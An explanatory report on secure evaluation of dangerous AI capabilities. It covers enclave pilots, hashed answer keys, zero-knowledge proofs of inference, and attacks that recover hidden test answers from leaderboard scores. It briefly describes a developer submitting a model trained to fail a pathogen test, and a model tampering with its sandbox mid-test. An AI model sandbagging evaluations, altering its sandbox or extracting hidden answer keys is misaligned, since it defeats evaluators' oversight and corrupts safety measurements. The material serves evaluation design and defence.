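The first attempt to use a GPU enclave for an AI test between two organisations was very small. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. In place of a secret model and secret questions, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an early and very weak public language model, and UK AISI supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's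 cloud, so neither party owned the computer.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest was spent writing the test code and agreeing to it. The organisations could still see quite a lot of each other's work. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, and Anthropic could read the test code but not the questions (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

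Beers and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, prematurely concluded from this trial and a similar project on social media data that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. The trial had protected nothing anyone wanted to steal, and a developer could reasonably object to exposing its architecture.

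The 2026 pilot used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google has not released. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its founder describes it as an action-oriented think tank and not exactly an auditor (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*).

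The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' test of chatbot safety, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In AILuminate's official test, the prompts normally go to a chatbot on the developer's own service. This time, Google's weights and AVERI's encrypted prompts went into an enclave on Google's cloud. The enclave had a single NVIDIA H100 GPU and a processor with Intel's memory encryption. AVERI decrypted the outputs, and its staff graded them.

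Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

PySyft is OpenMined's software for letting people compute on data they can't see. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps.

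1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the test items and the test code. They agree to go ahead.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can supply a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
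5. Both parties upload their secrets and their code, with any sensitive parts of the code blacked out for the other side.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
7. With both approvals, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand.

The blacked-out code might copy the questions and send them out. An *allow-list* of agreed operations can prevent this. A language model's code is a long series of basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which come from public libraries like PyTorch. The way a developer combines these operations may be a trade secret, but the operations themselves aren't. The enclave can therefore check that the hidden lines use only operations on the list, none of which can send data anywhere.

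### How much Google could have seen

Half of the 30 people who wrote the pilot's technical paper work at Google, but the paper openly describes where the pilot fell short of its design.

The allow-list works only if the model runs entirely on operations from public libraries, and Gemini doesn't. Replacing Google's proprietary operations would have been too much work, so some of the code went uninspected. AVERI knew this and accepted it. If the uninspected code had written the prompts somewhere Google could later read them, the review would not have caught it. Encrypted memory would not have prevented it either, because it keeps outsiders from reading the memory but doesn't control what a program running inside does.

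AVERI also couldn't fully check the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the process that produces the hashes from the code. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the code and get the same hash. The evaluators could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but couldn't prove for themselves that this version matched the source code.

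Lastly, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, every participant makes its own checks and nobody has to trust a central service. In the pilot, Google ran that service, owned the model and operated the data centre. An enclave normally protects customers from a cloud company that has little interest in their data, but here the cloud company was the one party the prompts were supposed to be hidden from, and it had physical access to the machine.

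Nothing suggests that Google looked, and it would have risked a scandal just to read some prompts written to test a small model. The enclave also makes an accidental leak through stored logs much less likely. For an ordinary test whose owner mainly fears contamination, the pilot was a real improvement on a promise of zero data retention. But a set of questions about growing pathogens could attract a thief inside the company or a foreign intelligence service, and the evaluators were still relying heavily on Google for protection against either.

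Some of this would be easy to change. The parties could rent the enclave from a company that owns neither the model nor the questions, as in the 2024 trial, and let the evaluator check the attestation without going through Google. A developer might not want its weights in another company's data centre, but it would then be refusing the same protection it asks the evaluator to accept.

The size of the model is a harder problem, because the largest models most need testing for dangerous abilities and are the hardest to put in an enclave. Trask and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "frontier-class", but it fitted on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. They say that the largest models are growing past trillions of parameters (individual weights). At two bytes each, a trillion parameters need about 2,000 GB, or 25 such GPUs, just to store them. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current enclaves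 are generally unsuitable for models of several thousand gigabytes. Spreading a model over many machines also creates new leaks, because the timing of messages between them can reveal something about its design. OpenMined listed this among the problems to solve after its 2024 trial.

Readers also learn nothing about Gemini from the pilot, because the technical paper gives no scores, refusal rates or number of prompts. The paper gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Its claim that enclaves slow computation by less than 5% comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and not from the pilot, though the 1% slowdown that Rajore and colleagues measured for Llama 2 makes it believable. The pilot shows that a company and an evaluator can get a real test through the whole procedure, but not yet that the results are useful.

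"Double-blind" is also a slightly misleading name. In a medical trial, it means neither the patients nor the doctors know who received the drug, so their hopes can't affect the results. But AVERI's staff knew they were grading a Google model. To blind them, someone would have to mix Gemini's answers with those of other models and remove the names.

### Problems an enclave leaves in place

An enclave keeps flawed questions secret along with sound ones, and if the answer key is wrong, the test will produce a wrong score with a valid signature. Rajore and colleagues point out that an auditor can run a checking program inside the enclave and receive only its verdict. Such a program could easily find duplicate items or missing answers, but it would take an expert or a capable AI model to notice that an answer about viruses is wrong.

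The enclave's outputs can also reveal test content. The paper's diagram shows only overall figures going to the evaluator, but in the pilot AVERI received the model's responses, which it needed for grading. Responses often repeat part of the question. If the parties had agreed in step 7 to send the responses to Google too, Google could have reconstructed many of the prompts without breaking any encryption. Even scores alone can reveal parts of an answer key to someone who collects enough of them.

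The enclave also makes it harder for the developer to catch an evaluator who misuses a version of the model without refusals, because the developer can't see the prompts. The developer can approve test code that limits the number of prompts, or require an automatic filter inside the enclave, but a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would also block the test. The developer still has to vet the evaluator.

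An enclave that lets no messages out can't host tests that need web search, such as SecureBio's protein design tasks. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with agent tests in which a very capable model might tamper with its own sandbox (the closed environment that confines it). They say that after tampering the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the enclave computes its hashes as the software loads, so it can miss later changes. Their paper gives the example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the enclave has sent out its signed hash. Catching a model that altered its sandbox halfway through a test would likewise require the enclave to keep measuring while the test ran.

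Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay tests on secure hardware more than the hardware itself does. They would like checking an enclave to become as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser. Until then, the procedure will be difficult to fit into the short time that outside evaluators usually get with an unreleased model.

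## Can a test be published without its answers, so that no host is needed?

In 2023 Bricman proposed publishing the questions of a dangerous test openly and protecting the answers the way a well-run website protects passwords. The website passes your password through a one-way function, stores only the result, and checks whether what you type next time produces the same result. With the answers protected this way, anyone could test a model on their own computer, without a host.

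### How a hashmark works

The one-way function is the same kind of *hash* that a host can use to commit to a set of questions. Anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches the published hash. Bricman's scheme, called a hashmark, adds a *salt*, extra text that goes into the function along with the answer. The salt is the question itself, so the answer "carbon dioxide" has unrelated hashes for two different questions. An attacker therefore can't prepare one table of hashed answers and use it against the whole test.

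Suppose a group of bakers writes a test this way.

1. One baker writes "What is the full scientific name of baker's yeast?", hashes the answer "saccharomyces cerevisiae" with the question as salt, and sends the question and the hash to an organiser.
2. The organiser sends the question, without the hash, to the other bakers. Each of them hashes an answer in the same way and returns it, or returns a blank if unsure.
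3. The organiser drops any question that too few bakers answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers.

A developer can now put the question to a model, hash the reply and compare the result with the published hash. This shows whether the reply is right, but a wrong reply doesn't reveal the correct answer. The organiser never sees a readable answer key, so nobody can steal one from them.

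The agreement check is a clever but crude way to review answers nobody else can read. A baker who wrote "S. cerevisiae" would be right, but the organiser would see only a disagreement. The check also drops questions that only one or two specialists can answer, which could be the most important ones in a test of rare and dangerous knowledge.

### Guessing the answers

A hash protects an answer only if there are too many possible answers to try. The baking question about the loaf that would not rise has three options, any combination of which may be correct, so there are only 2³ = 8 possible answers. An attacker can hash all eight and see which one matches the published hash.

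Bricman's main defence is to make each guess slow. The proposal uses argon2id, a hash function designed to be slow and to need a lot of memory, with settings that allow about one hash a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying every answer to the loaf question would still take only eight minutes. An item with ten statements has 1,023 possible answers if at least one statement is correct, and trying them all would take about 17 hours. For a test of 322 such items, the length of the original Virology Capabilities Test, one core would need about 229 days. But an attacker can rent 100 cores and finish in a little over two days. At five cents per core per hour, the whole answer key would cost about $275.

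Open answers are harder to guess, but not always by much. If an attacker knows that the answer is one of 10,000 fungus names in a catalogue, trying them all at one hash a minute takes 10,000 minutes, or just under seven days, on one core. A hundred cores would take 100 minutes and cost about $8. The attack may be even faster, because the hash settings require going through 100 MiB of memory 128 times, about 13 GB in all, and an efficient program could probably do that in much less than a minute.

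The test's owner could choose a slower hash, but it would slow honest users as well as attackers. For each test answer, an honest user computes one hash and an attacker computes one per candidate, so the attacker's work is the user's work multiplied by the number of candidates, however slow the hash is. Keeping the salt secret would stop the guessing, but users could then check answers only by asking whoever held the salt, and that party would be a host.

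Bricman therefore wants answers that are obscure but unambiguous, such as a chemical's standard name or its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. These requirements conflict, because answers with one agreed spelling tend to come from a catalogue, which can be used as a list of guesses. SMILES also needs care, because ethanol can be written as either "CCO" or "OCC", and the two have different hashes.

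A capable language model makes guessing much faster because it can rank the candidate answers. Bricman points out that a model may rarely get a question right on its first attempt but do so fairly often within 100 attempts. Hashing 100 replies takes less than two hours on one core, compared with a week for the catalogue. The attacker can then compare these hashes with the published one to identify the right reply, and so get a reliable answer from an unreliable model.

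Bricman responds that the aim is to make the attack unattractive, since no scheme can stop someone with unlimited resources. A model that ranks the right answer among its first 100 guesses also arguably has some of the knowledge already. This defence is reasonable if the attacker could look the answer up elsewhere, but much weaker if the hard part is knowing which of several plausible laboratory methods works, because the hash confirms exactly that. Models have also improved a great deal since 2023, and although the owner can use a slower hash function for the next test, they cannot recall copies of the hashes already published.

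### Public questions

A hashmark hides only the answers, so it is no use for a test like BioTIER, whose prompts are themselves sensitive. Bricman notes that even harmless-looking questions can draw attention to a dangerous subject, and that visibly hiding the answers may encourage people to look for them. According to an article the paper cites about the contents of an al-Qaeda computer, the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly warned how easy the weapons were to make.

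One of Bricman's remedies is to mix the sensitive questions with many less sensitive ones. This makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are high-stakes, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% by answering only those correctly. Another remedy is to release the test in stages, with the answers to one batch unlocking the next. But a model that fails the first batch would never reach the second, even if it could answer those questions, and one error in the answer key could lock everyone out.

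Hashmarks also do little about contamination. A developer can read the questions, research the answers and train a model on them, or use the hashes as a training signal as often as it likes. The format excludes most demanding tests too, because hashes can't be used to give partial credit for a free-text explanation or to grade an agent's hour of work designing a protein.

A developer can also lie about the result. Bricman describes hashmarks as useful only to people who genuinely want to know what their own models can do, and suggests that cryptographic proofs might one day let them convince others that their results are true.

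### Proving a score without showing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning the secret that makes it true. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use short proofs of this kind in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show that a model with private weights got the score its developer reports.

The developer publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to one model. Software then translates the model into a list of arithmetic constraints that any correct run of the model must satisfy. The developer runs the test and, for each answer, produces a proof that a model with the published hash gives this output for this input. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. A further proof can combine these proofs so that readers see only the total.

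Customers can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from the weights that were evaluated. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that an outside evaluator otherwise can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. An enclave can also link the tested model to the one customers use, but everyone has to trust the chip maker.

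With a private test, the developer would also publish a hash of the questions and keep the questions and the model's replies inside the proof. South and colleagues concede that a score on an unknown test is "information-free in a vacuum". The score becomes useful when it can be compared with another model's score on a test with the same hash, or when a regulator or another trusted body vouches for the questions.

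Such a proof hides the questions and weights from readers, but whoever builds it needs both. Either the developer can read the questions or the host has the weights, so a proof doesn't solve the mutual privacy problem between them. It would be more useful where a developer already has the test. For example, SecureBio could publish a hash of each version it licenses, and a licensee could prove its score on that version to everyone else.

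A valid proof also doesn't show whether the score reflects the model's full ability. A developer that wanted a low score on a pathogen test could commit to a version trained to fail it, and every proof would still be valid. Later challenges would reveal whether the developer served customers a different version. But a good test of dangerous abilities often uses a version without trained refusals, whose weights differ from those of the public model, so the hashes wouldn't match even if the developer were honest.

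### What a proof costs

South and colleagues call their system "extremely slow". Their largest language model was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219 GB file. The system needs a separate proof for every token the model generates. At that rate, 322 one-token answers would take more than ten days, and 322 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 14 years, though many computers could share the work.

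These proofs now take much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, another system from 2024, on a model with seven billion weights. Qu, Sun and colleagues followed with a system for small language models in *zkGPT*. The largest advance came in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Solberg (2026) described another fast system in *Sable* the same month.

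| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, without a GPU | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, on average in batches of 24 | Yes |
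| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

The hardware differs and the proofs cover different things, so the times aren't strictly comparable. But FlashProve handles a model with 1.6 million times as many weights as nanoGPT, using one GPU and a machine with about 290 GB of memory. Pogorelec reports that proving a reply uses about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That would be too much computation for every customer's request, but a test is only a few thousand requests. At FlashProve's average speed, a 100-question test with one-letter answers would take about 15 minutes.

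Longer answers are harder to check. According to Solberg, FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the next token, assuming that the model always picks the most likely one. That suits a multiple-choice test, but many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

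Sable's proofs cover whole replies of up to 16,384 tokens, including any random word choices the model makes. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, so ten runs of a 322-question test would cost about $206 if each answer were that long. But the proofs leak information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public, which a host can download and run without it.

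Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that systems like FlashProve prove the behaviour of a converted copy of the model. The copy is needed because the proofs require whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services run on rounded decimals. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time on ordinary text. The difference seems tolerable for test scores, since Sable's copies of two Qwen3 models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, well inside the sampling error of a 100-question test.

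Song's alternative leaves the commercial service unchanged and proves only a random sample of its calculations. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check may be strict enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for a test, where changing one letter can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

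### When to do without a host

A hashmark is better than a host when the questions are safe to publish, the answers are short and hard to guess, and developers want to know the truth about their own models. A small company that no host will accept could use one without sending its weights anywhere or asking permission. Few existing tests of dangerous biology meet these conditions. SecureBio's virology, molecular biology and pathogen tests are multiple-choice, so their answers are easy to guess, and World-Class Biology needs a rubric rather than a short answer.

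A zero-knowledge proof is the better choice when a developer already has the questions and the public doubts its score. The proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker or copying the weights outside the company. If FlashProve's successors can handle the largest models, it would be especially useful for them, because they don't fit in today's enclaves. But if the developer shouldn't see the answer key, someone else has to mark the answers. And when a low score might mean only that the model refused or the prompt was poor, an outside host can ask for a different version and try again.

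## What can be worked out about a hidden test from its scores?

A host returns a score for each version of a model it tests, and comparing these scores can reveal information that no single score does. Suppose someone takes a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and the host reports only the total. The first attempt scores 61. The test-taker then changes the answer to question 17 from true to false, leaves the rest alone and submits again. If the total rises to 62, the statement in question 17 is false, and if it falls to 60, the statement is true.

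When a question has more than two options, the total can also stay at 61. Then the old and new answers are both wrong, and the baker can cross them out.

*Label inference* means working out a hidden answer key from the scores of chosen submissions, "label" being the usual machine-learning word for the correct answer to an item. Changing one answer at a time would take the baker 100 submissions, the original and one for each of 99 changes, because the original total then settles the last question. Changing many answers at once is quicker. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, compare the problem to a version of the board game Mastermind in which each guess at a hidden row of coloured pegs earns only a count of the pegs in the right place. Mathematicians have known since 1963 that for n two-option questions the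 number of totals needed grows in proportion to n/log n, so a test ten times as long needs less than ten times as many scores.

### Scores that give away several answers at once

Many contests report a more detailed score than the number of right answers. One is *log-loss*, which penalizes a model on each item by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6.

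The submitter can choose the probabilities so that every possible answer key produces a different score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two items and three options each. For the first item, the submitter gives options A, B and C probabilities of about 13.5%, 36.8% and 49.7%, so the penalty is 2, 1 or 0.70, depending on which option is correct. For the second item, the probabilities are about 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.1%, and the penalties are 8, 4 and 0.02. The table shows the average penalty for each possible pair of correct answers.

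| | Second answer is A | Second answer is B | Second answer is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First answer is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First answer is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the host reports a score of 3, the correct answers must be A and then B. No two cells contain the same score, so a single score always reveals both answers.

Whitehill tried this on a live Kaggle contest in May and June 2017. Contestants had to sort cervical scans into three categories. They could submit answers for the 512 test scans up to five times a day, and Kaggle reported the log-loss on all of them. Whitehill gave most scans equal probabilities for all three categories, so that their contribution to the score was known in advance, and gave a few scans probabilities chosen so that their labels could be worked out from the score. The first two submissions each tested one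 scan, the next 30 tested four at a time, and the rest tested six. Six scans with three possible labels each have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all against the score.

After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 labels, a perfect log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848, without training a classifier. Whitehill kept that place for about two weeks into the contest's second stage because Kaggle still used the same 512 scans for the provisional ranking. Whitehill fell to 225th in the final ranking, which used a larger set of scans, about three-quarters of them new.

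Whitehill couldn't find probabilities that reliably separated seven labels at once. Contests usually don't accept probabilities very close to zero, which caps the penalty for a wrong answer. Each extra three-way label triples the number of combinations whose scores have to fit under that cap, so when scores have only a few decimal places, some combinations can't be told apart.

With unlimited decimal places there would be no such limit. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, prove that one log-loss score can then reveal every label in a test of any size. Their method uses prime numbers. Suppose a test has five yes-or-no items, and the submitter gives "yes" the probabilities 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. Each numerator is a different prime, and each denominator is one more than its numerator. If the correct answers are no, yes, yes,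 no and yes, the probabilities given to those answers multiply to

1/3 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 1/8 × 11/12 = 165/6,912.

The submitter can calculate this product from the log-loss of 0.747. The submitter also knows that its denominator is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912, so its numerator must be 165. The only way to write 165 as a product of primes is 3 × 5 × 11, so the answer is yes for the items that received 3, 5 and 11.

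In practice, a single score is less dangerous than the proof implies. With the precision that computers ordinarily use, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered every label from one score only for tests of up to ten items, and never for tests of more than 47. On a set of 25,000 film reviews, they got 49% of the labels right from one score, about the same as random guessing. But with 5,000 scores they recovered all the labels, in about 53 milliseconds of computation.

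The *AUC* (area under the curve), another common score, depends only on how a model ranks items. It is the share of pairs of one "yes" item and one "no" item in which the model gives the "yes" item the higher probability. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example in which a contestant assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 to the four items on a test. If the AUC is 0.75, the answers must be yes, no, yes and no, in that order.

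An AUC of three-quarters on a four-item test requires four pairs of one "yes" and one "no" item, so there must be two items of each kind, with one pair in the wrong order. That happens only if the contestant swapped the two items in the middle of the ranking. The contestant would have learned less from a perfect AUC of 1, because it fits three different answer keys.

The trick works badly on larger tests. Whitehill proved that for any AUC strictly between 0 and 1, the number of answer keys that fit it can grow exponentially with the size of the test. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) gives an exact way to count them and shows that the number sometimes falls for a while as a test gets longer. A contestant with a very good classifier can still learn some of the labels. Suppose the contestant knows that a test has 45 "no" items and 55 "yes" items,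 and gets an AUC of 0.985. By Whitehill's calculation, that score confirms 24 labels, because the seven items ranked lowest must be "no" and the 17 ranked highest must be "yes".

Two kinds of score can also reveal more about the answers than either one alone. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three items and predicted probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Some answer keys produce the same log-loss and others produce the same AUC, but no two produce the same values for both.

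### Climbing a leaderboard with accuracy alone

Reporting only the percentage of correct answers prevents these tricks, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes one that needs only that percentage. For a set of yes-or-no items, the submitter sends in many random answer sheets and keeps those that score at least 50%. The final submission gives, for each item, the more common answer among the kept sheets. These sheets are slightly better than chance, by luck, and the vote combines their small advantages.

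The gain over chance grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of scores and n the number of items, so doubling the gain takes four times as many scores. On 4,000 items, a standard approximation suggests that 400 random answer sheets would produce a final score of about 57%. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 4,000 items on the public leaderboard and 8,000 other items. The final submission beat chance on the leaderboard items but stayed at about 50% on the others, because the leaderboard scores contained no information about them. Blum and Hardt developed this attack along with the Ladder, a leaderboard designed to resist it.

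Honest developers can do something similar by accident. A team that tries 50 versions of its model and keeps the highest-scoring one has partly selected for luck on those items. This is *adaptive overfitting*, in which scores rise because of repeated feedback on the same items, not because the model is more able. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls repeated scoring on a fixed hidden set "a slow information leak". It cites the ARC Prize organisers, who acknowledged a risk of overfitting after they had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles by 2024.

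It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. ImageNet, a test of image recognition, has 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on it and probably made thousands of unreported attempts, yet Feldman and colleagues note that the best models also did well on a freshly collected version. Part of the reason is that a random guess among 1,000 labels is rarely right, so researchers can learn little about any one image from each score. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet deliberately, starting with a good model and choosing between its most likely labels for each image. They gained about 3% using 5,000 scores.

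### How much one score can carry

Information theory limits how much one accuracy score can reveal about a hidden test, whatever method is used. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An accuracy score on n items can take n + 1 values, from 0 to n correct, so it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 8.3 bits for the 322 items of the original virology test.

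If each of the 322 items had two options, the answer key would contain 322 bits of information, and recovering it would take at least 39 scores. A real attack would need more, because scores don't spread evenly over their range. A random answer sheet would usually have between 143 and 179 correct answers, and its score would provide only about 5.2 bits.

Whitehill's attack on Kaggle used log-loss scores to recover 512 three-way labels in 98 rounds. The labels contained about 811 bits, so each round yielded an average of 8.3 bits, slightly below the maximum of 9.0 for an accuracy score on 512 items. Log-loss to five decimal places can in principle carry more than 20 bits, but its main advantage here was that it made the answers easy to decode.

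A host that returns more than a total raises the limit. The table shows how far, for a test of 322 items.

| What the host returns | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Number correct | 8.3 bits |
| Number correct and number refused | 15.7 bits |
| Number correct in each of four categories of about 80 items | 25.4 bits |
| Right or wrong for each item | 322 bits |

Results for each item are by far the most revealing, because the submitter can test an option on every item at once. On a test with four options per item, submitting all (a), then all (b), then all (c) reveals the whole key, since any item still unsolved must be (d). Items with more possible answers take more submissions. An item with ten statements has 1,023 possible answers, so trying them one by one could take 1,022 submissions.

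These limits apply to the total information a submitter can get from the scores, however clever the submissions are. In the 2025 ARC contest, teams averaged about ten entries each. Ten scores on a set of 120 puzzles carry at most 69 bits, while the answer to one puzzle can be a whole grid of coloured squares. A team would struggle to work out even a few answers from ten scores, but could easily use them to help decide which of its programs to enter.

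### When the submitter can't see the questions

Whitehill had all 512 scans and wanted their labels. Someone who submits a model to a hosted test of dangerous abilities normally has neither the questions nor the answers, unless the host queries the model on the submitter's own servers. Without the questions, learning that the answer to question 17 is "false" is useless.

Some Kaggle contests, which Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* calls "code competitions", also keep the questions hidden by running contestants' programs on unseen data. This protects the content of the test but doesn't stop overfitting.

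The simplest attack in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) starts with a program that always answers with the first option. The submitter keeps this program if it scores at least as well as chance, and otherwise switches to one that always answers with the second option. On a test of 322 four-option items whose correct options are random, one score can raise the expected result by no more than about 1.6 percentage points above chance.

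A submitter who can get more scores can write a program that sorts the questions into random groups based on their wording, then use the scores to find which answer option does better in each group. Acharya and Suresh show that hiding the questions makes little difference to how much this can raise the score. The final program would beat chance on the hidden test but not on new questions, and its author would still not know any of the test's questions or answers.

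For a hazardous test, this means the score can become misleading while the dangerous material stays secret. The host should worry about that, but it is a measurement problem, not an information hazard.

### Learning what a test covers

A submitted model reads every question, and its behaviour can depend on what it reads, so its score can reveal information about the questions. In the theory of overfitting, Acharya and Suresh, and Feldman and colleagues, treat each submitted classifier as a *query* about the test set, which the score answers.

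Suppose a model scores 70% on a hidden test of 200 baking questions, which is 140 right answers. Its builder then submits a second version that is identical except that it leaves blank any question containing the word "rye". This version scores 64%, or 128 right answers, so 12 of the questions the first version got right must mention rye. If the model is about as good with rye as with other subjects, the builder can estimate that around 17 questions mention it, without seeing any of the test's text.

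Contestants know that they can learn about a hidden test from its scores. Towards Data Science's *Kaggle hacking* (2022) is a first-hand account of using a submission to test a simple hypothesis about a protected dataset. A builder can also learn about a test without meaning to. If they add a thousand rye recipes to a model's training data and its score jumps, they have some evidence that the test has questions about rye, though the recipes may have improved the model in other ways too.

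Knowing which topics a test covers is usually harmless, and a good host publishes most of them. Some topics are exceptions, such as the one in BioTIER that SecureBio declines to name. For those, the host has to consider what people could confirm from its scores as well as what it discloses in its reports.

But a submitter can only use a score to confirm or rule out a guess, not to discover a subject they haven't thought of. A person who can write a good list of dangerous subjects already has much of the relevant knowledge. They would learn from the scores which of those subjects the specialists considered worth testing.

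Random variation also limits what scores can reveal about a hidden test. GPT-5.5's score on the virology test probably varied by about three questions from one run to the next. If a topic had only two or three questions, one run of a model like that could not reliably show whether the test included it. A simple program that always gives the same answer to the same question avoids this variation, so scores from a host that accepts arbitrary code are likely to reveal more than scores from one that accepts only ordinary language models.

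A submitter who already has the text of a question can check whether it is in the test by changing only the model's answer to that question and seeing whether the total score changes. A builder with leaked questions of uncertain origin could use this to find out which ones are real.

### What it would take to recover the text

Recovering unknown questions is much harder, because text contains far more information than an answer key does. However, English is highly predictable, so it contains less information than its length suggests. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates from human guessing games and from language models are both about one bit per character, compared with nearly five for random letters and spaces.

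If each of 322 questions is 600 characters long, the test contains about 193,000 bits at one bit per character. An accuracy score carries at most 8.3 bits, so recovering all the text would take more than 23,000 scores. Collecting that many at Kaggle's old limit of five submissions a day would take almost 13 years.

One bit per character is a rough estimate. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text keeps getting easier to predict as a model sees more of it, up to about 10,000 characters. A test with similar questions might therefore need fewer bits per character, while one full of unusual gene names might need more. Even at half a bit per character, working out the text would take over 11,000 scores.

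The estimate also assumes perfect efficiency, which strongly favors the attacker. Every score would have to be equally likely to take any of its 323 values, and every submission would have to reveal something new. The rye submission above used a whole score to answer one narrow question. Recovering a single 600-character question would take at least 72 scores under ideal conditions, and probably many times more in practice. Reconstructing the text is not a serious threat for a host that returns only totals to a few known submitters.

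A host can reveal far more by returning the model's responses. If each of the 322 responses is 500 tokens long, at about four characters per token, the host sends back about 644,000 characters. At one bit per character, they carry as much information as 77,000 accuracy scores could, all from a single run. The submitter would need no special encoding to extract the questions, since the model could repeat each one in its response.

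A program's logs can also leak parts of a hidden test. An error message might include the question that caused a crash, and a list of saved files might include other questions. Running time can also reveal information, because a program can take longer when it reads a particular word. A time reported to the nearest second within an hour has 3,600 possible values and can carry nearly 12 bits, more than the score. A host that rounds its scores but returns a full debugging log therefore leaves the larger leak open.

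When a host tests a commercial model through an API, the developer has the questions in its records and lacks only the answers, much as Whitehill did. If the test had 322 items with ten statements each, the answer key would contain about 3,220 bits, and the developer would need at least 387 accuracy scores to recover it without already knowing any of the answers.

A good model would reduce that number. Suppose it gets 250 answers right and narrows each of the other 72 to two possibilities. The developer then needs only 72 bits of information, which 12 scores could in theory supply. Feldman and colleagues' small gain on ImageNet suggests that a real attempt would fall well short of this, although their test was far larger and their model was often wrong.

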